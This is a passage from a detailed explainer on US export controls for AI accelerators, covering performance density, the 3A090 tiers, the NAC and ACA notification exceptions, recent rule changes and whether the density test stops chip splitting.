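Adding a small FinFET die to that package would produce an even odder result. TPP includes every processing unit on the chip, whatever process it was made on, but the applicable die area includes only non-planar silicon. With a 50 mm² FinFET input/output die, the package would have a density of 2,208 ÷ 50, or about 44, which is more than twice the H100's, despite using much older technology and having about a seventh of the TPP. The rule's wording is clear here, although BIS probably did not intend this result, so an exporter should ask for an official classification before assuming otherwise. Such combinations may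 become more common. *From Gate All Around to Complementary FETs*, a blog post by Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, describes products that increasingly combine planar, FinFET and gate-all-around dies.

### Disabling part of a die

Few large dies are free of defects, so manufacturers often disable the faulty cores and sell the chip with the rest working. The disabled cores still count towards the die area, so performance density falls in proportion to TPP.

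The A100's die was designed with 512 tensor cores, of which Nvidia enables 432. If all 512 ran at the A100's clock speed, the die would have a TPP of about 5,900 and a density of 7.16, compared with the A100's 6.04. Nvidia also sells this die as the A30, with 224 tensor cores enabled and a slightly higher clock speed. The A30 reaches 165 TFLOPS at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2,640 and its density is 2,640 ÷ 826, or about 3.2.

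Lowering the clock speed has the same effect. Both changes reduce density by reducing performance, whereas adding area to the chip reduces density without changing performance. The customer must also be unable to reverse the change. TPP is based on the highest speed theoretically possible, and BIS could reasonably count cores that a customer could turn back on with a software update.

### Where area figures come from

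Some manufacturers publish die areas, as Nvidia did for the A100 and H100. But the published figure may not be the applicable die area, a problem raised in the question to BIS about measuring it. A manufacturer might give the total for all the dies in a package, including planar ones, which don't count.

Under corrections that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made in April 2024, an exporter using the notification route must state the chip's performance density. Some exporters, such as distributors, may have no way of knowing this figure. If so, they can authorise BIS to ask the chip's designer, although BIS expects to have the figure already in most cases.

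When a manufacturer doesn't publish a chip's die area, outsiders can measure it. Teardown companies open the package and measure the silicon under a microscope. TechInsights advertises more than 100,000 chip teardowns on its *Compute* page. A teardown can also identify the type of transistor, which determines whether the die's area counts in the performance density calculation. Other analysts work from photographs, comparing the die with something of known size, such as the package or a memory stack. This method is cheaper but less accurate, especially if the camera was at an angle. It is also a common way to estimate the size of Chinese accelerators whose makers disclose little.

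Small percentage errors in length become larger percentage errors in area. A square die with the same area as the A100's would be about 28.7 mm on each side. Overestimating each side by 0.7 mm, or about 2.5%, makes the calculated area about 5% too large.

A 5% error in measuring die area can make a chip appear to be in the wrong tier. A chip with half the A100's TPP and half its area has a TPP of 2,496 on 413 mm², so its density is 6.04 and it is in the upper tier. If an analyst measures the die as 434 mm², the calculated density is 5.75, below the 5.92 cutoff, and the chip appears to be in the lower tier. If an area estimate may be off by 5% in either direction, a chip with a calculated density between about 5.64 and 6.23 could be on either side of that cutoff.

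A smaller uncertainty is whether to count the thin margin of unused silicon that remains around each die after the wafer is cut. The phrase "all die area" suggests including it, but makers may or may not do so in the area they publish. A margin that adds 0.1 mm to each dimension increases the area of a 10 mm by 10 mm die by 2%, but that of an A100-sized die by only 0.7%. The technical notes also don't give a rule for rounding. The A30's density is 3.196, which would round to 3.2, one of the lower tier's cutoffs, if one decimal place were used. Rounding doesn't change the A30's classification, because its TPP and density also meet the other test for that tier, but it could change the classification of a chip with a lower TPP.

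### What performance density tracks

Newer processes generally allow higher densities, because they fit more transistors into each square millimetre and can run them faster. But design matters at least as much, as a comparison of several chips shows:

| Chip | TPP | Applicable die area | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A30 | 2,640 | 826 mm² | 3.2 |
| AMD MI250 | about 5,800 | about 1,448 mm² | about 4.0 |
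| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.04 |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | about 2,400 mm² | about 8.7 |
| Nvidia H100 (server-board version) | about 15,800 | 814 mm² | about 19.4 |
| Nvidia B300 (GB300 version) | 60,000 | roughly 1,600 mm² | about 37.5 |

Performance density rose by a factor of 3.2 from the A100 to the H100, but transistors per square millimetre rose by only about 50%. Nvidia doubled the number of multiply-accumulates that each tensor core performs per clock cycle, enabled 22% more cores and raised the clock speed by 30%. The newer manufacturing process helped with all three changes, but Nvidia also devoted more of the chip's resources to AI arithmetic.

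The MI250 and A100 are made with closely related processes, yet the A100's performance density is about 50% higher. AMD designed the MI250 partly for scientific computing, and its peak 64-bit speed is more than four times the A100's. The circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up die area but add little to the TPP, which is based on whichever precision gives the highest value.

Number formats can also raise the performance density. At 16 bits, the B300 has a TPP of 40,000, which would give a density of 25. Its faster 4-bit arithmetic raises the density to 37.5 on the same die area. A high performance density is therefore weak evidence of an advanced manufacturing process, and a low one may only mean that the maker disabled half the chip. Even transistor density is hard to compare between product families, according to WikiChip's *Transistor Density*, partly because designers lay out circuits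 differently.

Performance density also doesn't reflect how quickly a chip can get data from its memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same density as the H100, although its memory is over 40% faster, which helps with many AI tasks. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a die area of 450 mm² has a density of 6.67. Adding 100 mm² of on-chip cache would probably make the chip faster in practice, but it would lower the density to 5.45, below the upper tier's cutoff.

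## Placing a chip in the control tiers

Entry 3A090 sorts AI chips into two tiers by TPP and performance density. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the upper tier, 3A090.a, is for the most powerful data-centre chips. The lower tier, 3A090.b, is for weaker chips that an actor with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. The tier matters most for sales to China, where an exporter can send lower-tier chips after notifying BIS, if BIS does not object, but needs a licence to send an upper-tier data-centre chip.

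A chip is in 3A090.a if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

A chip is in 3A090.b if it has either:

- a TPP of 2,400 or more but less than 4,800, and a performance density of 1.6 or more but less than 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a performance density of 3.2 or more but less than 5.92.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) kept these cutoffs when it reissued the entry in January 2025. Paragraph 3A090.c of that version covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately and does not affect a processor's tier.

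### The questions in order

An exporter can classify a chip by working through these questions and stopping at the first one that gives a result:

1. Does the chip have at least one digital processing unit? If not, it is outside both tiers.
2. Is its TPP 4,800 or more? If so, it is in 3A090.a.
3. Is its TPP below 1,600? If so, it is outside both tiers.
4. Does the maker design it or market it for data centres? If the maker does neither, it is outside both tiers.
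5. Is its performance density 5.92 or more? If so, it is in 3A090.a.
6. Is its performance density 3.2 or more? If so, it is in 3A090.b.
7. Is its TPP 2,400 or more and its performance density 1.6 or more? If so, it is in 3A090.b. If not, it is outside both tiers.

An exporter who follows this order needs the die area, often the hardest figure to find, only for data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800.

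The order of the questions also resolves an overlap in the wording. The 3.2 test for the lower tier has no upper limit on TPP, so some chips fit the description of both tiers. AMD's MI250, with a TPP of about 5,800 and a performance density of about 4.0, fits both, and question 2 puts it in the upper tier. AMD could not use the overlap to sell the chip in China by notification, because BIS closed that route to any data-centre chip that meets the parameters of 3A090.a.

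An AI accelerator outside both tiers normally still falls under 3A991.p, which requires a licence for far fewer destinations. Restrictions on particular buyers and uses also apply.

### Chips for uses outside data centres

Question 4 comes from a note to the entry. The note excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. A gaming chip that its maker also advertises for servers therefore doesn't qualify for the exclusion. BIS wrote that it added the note to keep the new cutoffs from covering more and more non-data-centre chips over time, and it asked the public how to refine the exclusion.

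The exclusion can give two products made from the same silicon different classifications. Nvidia's L4 data-centre card and GeForce RTX 4070 gaming card use the same die design, which has an area of about 295 mm². The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a performance density of 6.6, compared with about 1,870 and 6.3 for the RTX 4070. Both exceed the upper tier's density cutoff, so the L4 falls in that tier, but the exclusion keeps the RTX 4070 out of it.

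The exclusion does not apply above a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300 and falls under 3A090.a, although exporters may use the notification route because the card is not for data centres. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers, with about 11% fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700. That TPP is low enough for the exclusion, so the card is outside 3A090 despite a performance density of about 7.7.

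The Bureau of Industry and Security does not define "designed or marketed" in the entry. Its notification procedure offers some guidance, because it asks exporters for a datasheet or other document showing the chip's design goal and how the maker markets it. The classification depends on the maker's intentions, so it does not change if a customer later installs gaming cards in a server. An exporter who knows of such a plan would still have to check the end-use controls.

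### The cutoffs as areas of silicon

Dividing a chip's TPP by a density cutoff gives the applicable die area that the chip must exceed to stay below that cutoff. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs more than 500 mm² (1,600 ÷ 3.2) to be outside both tiers. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 mm².

At a TPP of 2,400, the relevant density cutoff falls from 3.2 to 1.6, so the area a chip needs to stay outside both tiers doubles to more than 1,500 mm². A conventional die cannot be that large, because the optical equipment exposes at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) of the wafer at a time. A conventional design this fast therefore needs at least two dies in its package. Just below a TPP of 4,800, it needs about 3,000 mm², which takes at least four dies. The American company Cerebras makes a single die of about 46,000 mm² by connecting circuits across many exposures,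 but the die's TPP is far above 4,800, so it is in the upper tier regardless of its area.

The upper tier's boundary works the same way. At a TPP of 1,600, a chip is in the upper tier if its die area is 270 mm² or less. That limit rises steadily to about 811 mm² just below a TPP of 4,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the upper tier whatever their area.

On a graph of TPP against die area, chips outside both tiers lie below a line that is flat at 1,600 up to 500 mm², climbs to 2,400 at 750 mm², stays flat until 1,500 mm² and climbs to 4,800 at 3,000 mm². The upper tier begins at a second line, which is flat at 1,600 up to 270 mm², climbs to 4,800 at 811 mm² and then stays flat. The lower tier is the space between the two lines. It contains no chips of 270 mm² or less, or of 3,000 mm² or more.

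This table gives the TPP ranges for data-centre chips of several sizes:

| Applicable die area | Outside both tiers | Lower tier (3A090.b) | Upper tier (3A090.a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mm² | below 1,600 | none | 1,600 or more |
| 300 mm² | below 1,600 | 1,600 to below 1,776 | 1,776 or more |
| 500 mm² | below 1,600 | 1,600 to below 2,960 | 2,960 or more |
| 600 mm² | below 1,920 | 1,920 to below 3,552 | 3,552 or more |
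| 750 mm² | below 2,400 | 2,400 to below 4,440 | 4,440 or more |
| 858 mm² (largest conventional die) | below 2,400 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 4,800 or more |
| 1,500 mm² | below 2,400 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 4,800 or more |
| 2,000 mm² | below 3,200 | 3,200 to below 4,800 | 4,800 or more |
| 3,000 mm² | below 4,800 | none | 4,800 or more |

Over a wide range of die areas, adding silicon therefore does little to raise the TPP a chip can have while staying outside both tiers. A chip with one 800 mm² die stays outside them if its TPP is below 2,400. With two such dies, the limit rises only to 2,560.

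### Nine Nvidia data-centre chips

The following classifications use Nvidia's published speeds and the die areas of its chips. All the dies are made with FinFET processes, so their whole area counts. The speeds are for dense computation, each at a precision that gives the chip's highest TPP.

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
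| H100 (server-board version) | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Upper |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.04 | Upper |
| L4 | 121 | about 1,940 | 295 mm² | 6.6 | Upper |
| A30 | 165 | 2,640 | 826 mm² | 3.20 | Lower |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.91 | Outside |
| A10 | 125 | 2,000 | 628 mm² | 3.18 | Outside |
| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 815 mm² | 2.45 | Outside |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.14 | Outside |
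| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 295 mm² | 5.2 | Outside |

The L4 is in the upper tier even though it is a small card that draws 72 watts and has about an eighth of the H100's TPP. The A10 and V100 have a slightly higher TPP than the L4 but are outside the tiers because their dies are more than twice as large.

BIS describes this tier as the most powerful data-centre chips, and it is hard to see the L4 as one of them. Its memory supplies data at 300 GB/s, a third of the V100's rate, and it has no NVLink connection for joining many cards. However, the V100 draws up to 300 watts for about the same peak speed, so a buyer with a limited power supply could run about four times as many L4s.

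The H20, L20 and L2 are chips that Nvidia prepared for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rule. Each is just below a different cutoff:

- The H20 has a TPP 1.3% below 2,400. On its 814 mm² die, the 3.2 density cutoff would not apply until a TPP of about 2,600, so the 2,400 line is the one that limits it.
- The L20 is well clear of 2,400, but its performance density is about 2% below 3.2.
- The L2 has a performance density of 5.2, high enough for the lower tier, but its TPP is 3.5% below 1,600, the minimum for either tier.

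The L2 uses the same die design as the L4 but runs at about 80% of the speed. The L4 is in the upper tier, while the L2 is outside both tiers. If Nvidia had slowed the L4 by only 12%, its TPP would have been about 1,700 and its performance density about 5.8, which would have put it in the lower tier.

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster and its NVLink speed is the same. Memory and NVLink speed don't affect its tier. In 2025 the US government restricted the H20 separately, so the cutoffs alone no longer determined whether Nvidia could ship it to China.

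The A10, which Nvidia launched in 2021 before any of these rules existed, is even closer to a cutoff than the three chips for China. At its TPP of 2,000, a chip needs an area of more than 625 mm² to be outside both tiers, and the A10 has 628 mm². If it ran at 126 TFLOPS instead of 125, it would be in the lower tier. For a chip this close to a cutoff, an exporter should use the manufacturer's exact figures rather than an estimated area.

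The A30 shows the effect of the step at a TPP of 2,400. Its performance density is just below 3.2, which would put it outside both tiers if its TPP were under 2,400. Its TPP is 2,640, however, and at that level only a density below 1.6 would exempt it. Slowing the chip by about 10% would have put it outside both tiers.

### When a factory has to classify a chip

The company that manufactures a chip may not know how the finished product will perform. Under the January 2025 rule, a factory or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a and intended for data centres. A logic chip counts as advanced if it has non-planar transistors or is made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or less. Other exporters do not have to make this presumption.

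A chip designer that BIS has approved or authorised can overcome the presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a by providing a datasheet or statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside that control. Otherwise, the factory or a packaging company on BIS's approved list can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the factory packages the chip itself, it must do so outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed from 2029.

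The company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually overestimates the count, so a result below the limit is safe. If the estimate is close to the limit, the company can count the transistors with chip-design software.

The transistor limit is only a rough substitute for the tiers. The L4 and the RTX 4070 use the same die, which has about 35.8 billion transistors, so a factory would have to presume that both are upper-tier data-centre chips until an approved or authorised designer showed otherwise. That presumption would be wrong for the RTX 4070, which is a gaming card. In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder for some designers to overcome. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the ways to overcome it now depend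 on where an unapproved designer, or its ultimate parent company, is based.

### Boards, servers and other products

Customers usually buy accelerators on cards or in servers, and the chip's classification carries over to these products. 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain any chip meeting the limits of 3A090.a. BIS left 4A090.b empty in October 2023 but later used it for products containing lower-tier chips.

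One qualifying chip is enough to bring a server under 4A090, so the number of chips in it makes no difference. A server with a single L4 is in 4A090.a. A server with eight L20s is outside 4A090, although its chips have a combined TPP of about 15,300, nearly that of an H100. The exclusion for non-data-centre chips also applies to computers, so an RTX 4070 does not bring a desktop computer under 4A090.

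Some products already belong to another entry on the control list. Many servers, for instance, have encryption functions that put them in 5A002. BIS added a paragraph ending in .z to nine such entries for products that also meet the limits of 3A090 or 4A090. A 5A002 server that contains an H100 is therefore in 5A002.z. Likewise, a chip that meets the descriptions of both 3A001 and 3A090 is in 3A001.z.

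The first version of these paragraphs unintentionally made some computers easier to export to many countries if they contained a restricted chip. A powerful computer in 4A003 needed a licence for every country except Canada, on national security grounds. If it contained a 3A090 chip, it moved to 4A003.z, which required a licence only for the countries that the AI chip controls covered. BIS restored the older controls in April 2024, so an exporter of a .z product now has to check both sets of requirements.

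### Which destinations need a licence

The destinations changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had imposed a worldwide licence requirement. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text had stayed in the regulations. Some older copies of 3A090 still list the worldwide requirement.

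An exporter now needs a licence, or a licence exception, to send chips in either tier to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6. Morrison Foerster describes this as a return to the earlier requirements. The countries covered include China, Macau, Russia and those BIS added in 2023.

The new rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. Sales there to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS's summary refers to "advanced semiconductors" without distinguishing the tiers, so an exporter of a lower-tier chip to one of these five countries should check the amended section, 742.6(a)(6)(iii), before shipping.

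Elsewhere, the licence requirement depends on the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company is located. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023, but the dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether it still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) lists the goods the requirement covers as both tiers of 3A090, both paragraphs of 4A090 and the related .z items.

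For example, an exporter needs a licence to send an A30 to the French subsidiary of a Chinese company, but would not normally need one under these chip controls to send it to a French company with a French parent. However, the November 2026 rule requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chip is for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

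The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to send certain chips to China and Macau, but left the chips in the same tiers. Applications for lower-tier chips already received case-by-case review.

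## Exporting a mid-range chip by notification

License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) lets an exporter send mid-range AI chips to China without a licence. The exporter must notify BIS first, and BIS then has 25 calendar days to review the sale and decide whether to require a licence. BIS created the exception in October 2023, in the same rule as the two tiers.

### Which chips qualify

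Section 740.8 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, sets the conditions. NAC covers items in 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z entries, apart from data-centre products that meet the limits of 3A090.a. Two groups of chips therefore qualify:

- data-centre chips in the lower tier, 3A090.b, such as Nvidia's A30;
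- chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card.

In a heading of the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described NAC as being for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities". That description fits the RTX 4090 but not the A30, a server accelerator.

Computers that contain these chips also need a notification, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. If a server also has controlled encryption functions, the exporter must meet the conditions of the separate licence exception for encryption products.

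NAC nominally applies to Macau and every country in group D:5. But other restrictions prevent its use for embargoed and sanctioned countries such as Russia and Iran, so in practice it matters mainly for China.

### The procedure

Suppose a distributor wants to sell 1,000 A30s to a Chinese hospital group over the course of a year. The procedure would be:

1. The distributor obtains a written purchase order. Commercial samples don't need one, but they do need a notification.
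2. At least 25 days before the first shipment, it submits the notification through SNAP-R, BIS's online application system. It gives the A30's TPP and performance density and attaches a datasheet or other document showing how Nvidia designs and markets the chip. The distributor doesn't need an official classification from BIS, though having one can settle technical doubts in advance.
3. BIS reviews the notification together with the other agencies that handle export controls.
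4. If BIS decides within the 25 days that the sale needs a licence, it tells the distributor. Otherwise, the distributor looks up the result on the 25th day in STELA, BIS's tracking system, and finds either a confirmation number or a refusal. The confirmation number goes into the export filing.

One notification can cover all 1,000 cards, because the buyer and the product stay the same. The quantity and value can be estimates of future sales, but the distributor needs a purchase order for every shipment. It would have to notify BIS again to sell the hospital group more cards than the notification stated, or to sell any to another customer.

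The review can take longer than 25 days because the count pauses during a lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event such as extreme weather, or a system failure lasting several days.

### Why BIS wanted notifications

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that notifications would let it and its partner agencies evaluate the national security risk of chips in this range. That risk depends on who buys the chips and how many they get, which TPP does not measure.

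In *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*, Albanese (2023) asked the White House budget office on BIS's behalf for permission to collect the notifications. According to the memo, NAC was meant to avoid burdening exporters unnecessarily and to give BIS more oversight of sales to China and Macau through a "prior notification and approval process". "Approval" is accurate because BIS can refuse.

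Exporters could not originally use NAC for any military end use or military end user. In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the paragraph containing this ban, which it considered redundant. NAC already excluded nearly all sales that need a licence under part 744 of the regulations, which contains the general controls on military buyers and uses. However, BIS had written in October 2023 that the ban covered more countries than the part 744 controls, so the deletion may have narrowed the restriction for some destinations. An exporter selling to a foreign military should check the part 744 rules for that country.

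### The split into NAC and ACA

NAC originally covered countries in groups D:1 and D:4 as well, but exporters had to notify BIS only about shipments to Macau or a D:5 country. In April 2024 BIS moved the transactions that need no notification into a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

ACA covers the same products. An exporter can use it to send A30s to a Saudi company, for example, unless that company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The exporter still needs a purchase order, and the restrictions on buyers and uses still apply.

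The April 2024 rule also extended the notification requirement to cover shipments to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. An exporter sending A30s to the French subsidiary of a Chinese company must now notify BIS, as it would for a shipment to China.

Transfers within China also fall under ACA. If the Chinese hospital group resold its A30s to another company in China, it would need a purchase order but would not have to notify BIS. BIS therefore reviews the first Chinese buyer but may not review later ones.

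### How notification compares with a licence

Under NAC, a sale normally goes ahead unless officials find a reason to stop it within 25 days. A licence applicant cannot ship until BIS approves the sale, for which the general deadline is 90 days. BIS can also pause that deadline for more reasons than under NAC, including to wait for information from the applicant.

A notification also takes less work than a licence application. BIS forecast that exporters would spend 950 hours a year on 3,000 notifications, or about 19 minutes each. An exporter seeking a licence under the January 2026 policy for the H200 and less advanced chips must certify, among other things, that supply in the United States is sufficient and that production for China will not divert factory capacity from American customers, according to the rule in the Federal Register.

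An exporter who has heard nothing from BIS by the 25th day does not automatically have permission to ship. STELA may still show a refusal, and section 740.8 does not provide for automatic approval if no result appears. The section also gives no criteria for refusing a notification.

After a refusal, the exporter can apply for a licence. Under the October 2023 rule, BIS reviewed applications to send chips in either tier to China with a presumption of denial. In April 2024, BIS introduced case-by-case review for NAC-eligible chips, which it considered less sensitive.

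The uncertainty is greatest for a company designing a new chip for China. Development takes years and is expensive, but BIS decides only when the company notifies it about a particular product and buyer. A BIS classification can confirm the chip's tier, but not whether BIS will object to a sale. The company could get an earlier indication of that by submitting a notification for a few samples, which don't require a purchase order. But by the time it had samples, it would already have paid for most of the design, and BIS could still refuse a bulk order.

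Nvidia's choices suggest this uncertainty matters. The H20 and the other chips it made for China after the October 2023 rule were outside both tiers, so they needed no notification. With the H20's die area, a lower-tier chip could have had a TPP of almost 4,800, about twice the H20's. Nvidia gave up that performance, perhaps because it expected BIS to refuse or because its customers wanted a dependable supply. The US still restricted H20 sales to China in 2025, even though the chip was below both tiers.

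### Notifications in practice

BIS's figure of 3,000 notifications a year is a forecast made before NAC took effect. BIS expected only 200 licence applications a year from the same rule's changes to licence requirements. Its forecasts can be far off. For example, it predicted 1,700 applications a year under the October 2022 rule but received fewer in the first year.

The numbers of notifications and refusals would be much more useful, but the law limits what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can publish. When a commenter asked for fuller licensing statistics, BIS replied that it must withhold certain categories of information unless disclosure is in the national interest. The law makes an exception for some requests from congressional committees.

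The best-known possible refusal involved AMD. In March 2024, Bloomberg's Hawkins (2024) reported that AMD had hit a government "roadblock" while trying to sell an AI chip tailored for China. According to BusinessLIVE's *US firm hits roadblock selling AI chip tailored for China* (2024), officials told AMD that the chip was too powerful to sell without a licence, even though AMD had designed it to meet the export restrictions and it was weaker than its products for other markets. The South China Morning Post's *US blocks AMD from selling AI chip tailored for China without licence* identified the chip as the MI309. The story came from unnamed sources, and neither AMD nor the Commerce Department had commented when TechNode's *AMD's customized AI chip for Chinese market fails to secure US approval* (2024) appeared.

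This sounds like a refused NAC notification. AMD asked for a go-ahead and learned that it needed a licence, which is what happens when BIS objects. AMD would not normally have needed to ask about a chip outside both tiers. It could not have used NAC for a chip in the upper tier, and a company trying to comply would have had little reason to design one.

The chip's tier remains unconfirmed, however. Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD's custom Instinct MI309 GPU for China fails export license test* that the specifications were unclear, so outsiders could not calculate its TPP or performance density. AMD may instead have asked BIS to classify the chip and been told it was in the upper tier.

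The lower tier would have been narrow for a chip of this kind. If AMD had used the MI300X's dies, the applicable die area would have been about 2,400 mm², and the MI309 would have been in the lower tier only with a TPP between about 3,840 and 4,800, or 18% to 23% of the MI300X's. AMD would have needed a licence above that range and would not have needed to notify BIS below it. The lower tier is still the most likely explanation, but the reports do not establish it.

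### After the November 2026 rule

NAC and ACA probably remain available. The November 2026 rule removed several licence exceptions along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster, but NAC and ACA are older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security announces no change to either in its summary of the new rule. However, the rule amends part 740, which contains both exceptions, so an exporter should check the current text of section 740.8 before relying on them.

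The new licence requirements limit the use of that text even if BIS left it unchanged. ACA covers destinations in D:1 and D:4, but not the five countries to which BIS extended the licence requirement because of diversion risks. An exporter could therefore send A30s to a Saudi company without notifying BIS but might need a licence to send them to a Malaysian one.

The new control on data centres has a similar effect. BIS put it in part 744, and neither NAC nor ACA overrides most licence requirements in that part, so an exporter would need a licence even for lower-tier chips if it knew they were for a data centre that the control covers. About 4,550 A30s would reach the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, but a much smaller shipment could need a licence if the data centre already had other chips. The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops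 and social media companies use.

### Arguments over a middle tier

BIS argues for a middle tier on the grounds that controls should match the risk a chip poses. With a single cutoff, it would have to require licences for chips like the A30 or let them go to China without any review. With notification, it can allow a sale to a hospital and stop one to a company building a large AI cluster. BIS also learns where the chips are going, which could help it decide whether to move the cutoffs. The argument is especially strong for gaming cards, since most of their buyers don't want to train AI models.

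The main security objection is that buyers can accumulate chips. Six A30s have about the same combined TPP as one H100, and NAC does not limit how many an exporter can send. BIS could refuse a large order, but it would have to notice if a buyer spread its purchases among several sellers or bought from other companies in China. It would also have to work quickly, because at the forecast rate of 3,000 notifications a year, about 200 would be under review at any time.

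Exporters object instead that BIS can close the notification route without published criteria, which makes it much like a licence with a shorter deadline and gives chip designers little to plan around. If American companies avoid the middle tier for this reason, Chinese customers may buy from other suppliers, and BIS will receive few notifications, so it will learn little.

A separate tier for mid-range chips is justified if BIS uses it to judge buyers, which a numerical cutoff cannot do. But officials reportedly objected to how powerful the MI309 was. If BIS would refuse a chip for every Chinese buyer, the tier acts only as an unpublished cutoff for that chip, which its designer discovers after building it. Publishing a lower cutoff for data-centre chips would spare designers the expense of building chips they can't sell to China, though BIS would then need to grant licences for any sales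 it still wanted to allow.

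## Testing whether performance density stops splitting

In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that performance density prevents the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would be as powerful as a restricted chip.

The argument is that a density cutoff stops a buyer who can't get one large chip from buying several small ones with the same total TPP. Cutting a chip into equal pieces divides its TPP and its die area by the same number, so each piece has the same density as the original. A density cutoff therefore applies to the pieces even when their TPP is too low for a TPP cutoff alone. The arithmetic is correct, but a piece with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both tiers at any density.

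### Cutting up an A100

Suppose a designer takes a data-centre chip like the A100, with a TPP of 4,992 on 826 mm², and cuts it into equal pieces that each go into a separate package:

| Pieces | TPP of each | Area of each | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.04 | Upper |
| 2 | 2,496 | 413 mm² | 6.04 | Upper |
| 3 | 1,664 | 275 mm² | 6.04 | Upper |
| 4 | 1,248 | 207 mm² | 6.04 | Outside |

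With a single cutoff at a TPP of 4,800, cutting the A100 in half would have been enough to get under it. The density test keeps the halves and thirds in the upper tier but doesn't affect the quarters. A buyer could combine four of them to get the A100's full TPP.

The designer may not need the fourth piece. Each third is only 4% above the 1,600 floor, so lowering the clock speed by slightly more than 4% puts it outside both tiers. Three of these slower chips together have about 96% of the A100's TPP.

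Real pieces would also have a slightly lower density than the original, because each package needs its own memory controllers and its own connection to the host computer. If these took up an extra 20 mm² per piece, the halves would have a density of 5.76 and the thirds 5.63. Both would drop to the lower tier, where an exporter can use the notification route. The extra area changes the A100's tier because the chip's density is only 2% above the cutoff. A quarter of an H100 with the same extra 20 mm² would still have a density of about 17.7, three times the cutoff.

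### What the floor means for small chips

The floor stays at 1,600 however powerful the original chip is, so a designer has to cut newer chips into more pieces. The table compares the number needed to get below 4,800, which would be enough without a density test, with the number needed to get below 1,600:

| Original chip | Pieces to get below 4,800 | Pieces to get below 1,600 | Area of each piece below 1,600 |
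|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2 | 4 | 207 mm² |
| H100 (server-board version) | 4 | 10 | 81 mm² |
| B300 (GB300 version) | 13 | 38 | 42 mm² |

The density test can at most triple the number of packages a buyer needs, apart from rounding, because 4,800 is three times 1,600. Whether it deters splitting depends on how much a buyer minds using up to three times as many.

Some minimum is necessary because a 5 mm² sliver of H100 silicon has the same performance density as the whole die. *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, a CNAS article from before the 2023 revision, raised the related problem that a limit on computing power alone would have to cover weaker chips and could catch the graphics processors in gaming computers. BIS has a separate exclusion for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so the minimum mainly benefits small server chips such as Nvidia's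 L2.

### Several dies in one package

A designer can't avoid the controls by putting the four quarters of the A100 in one package. The exporter has to add up the TPP of all the dies, which gives 4,992 again and puts the package in the upper tier. Even a package with two quarters is still controlled, since it has a TPP of 2,496 and a performance density of 6.04.

The rules treat four separate packages on one circuit board differently from dies in a single package, although the dies may be only a few centimetres further apart. Entry 4A090 measures each chip on the board individually, so it does not cover the board.

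A designer who splits a chip across packages loses the fast connections possible inside a single package. Nvidia links the two dies of a Blackwell chip at 10,000 GB/s, so that software can use them as one processor, while NVLink connects separate H100s at 900 GB/s. The rule on adding up TPP therefore forces the designer to use slower links, even though BIS no longer limits link speed.

### What splitting costs the buyer

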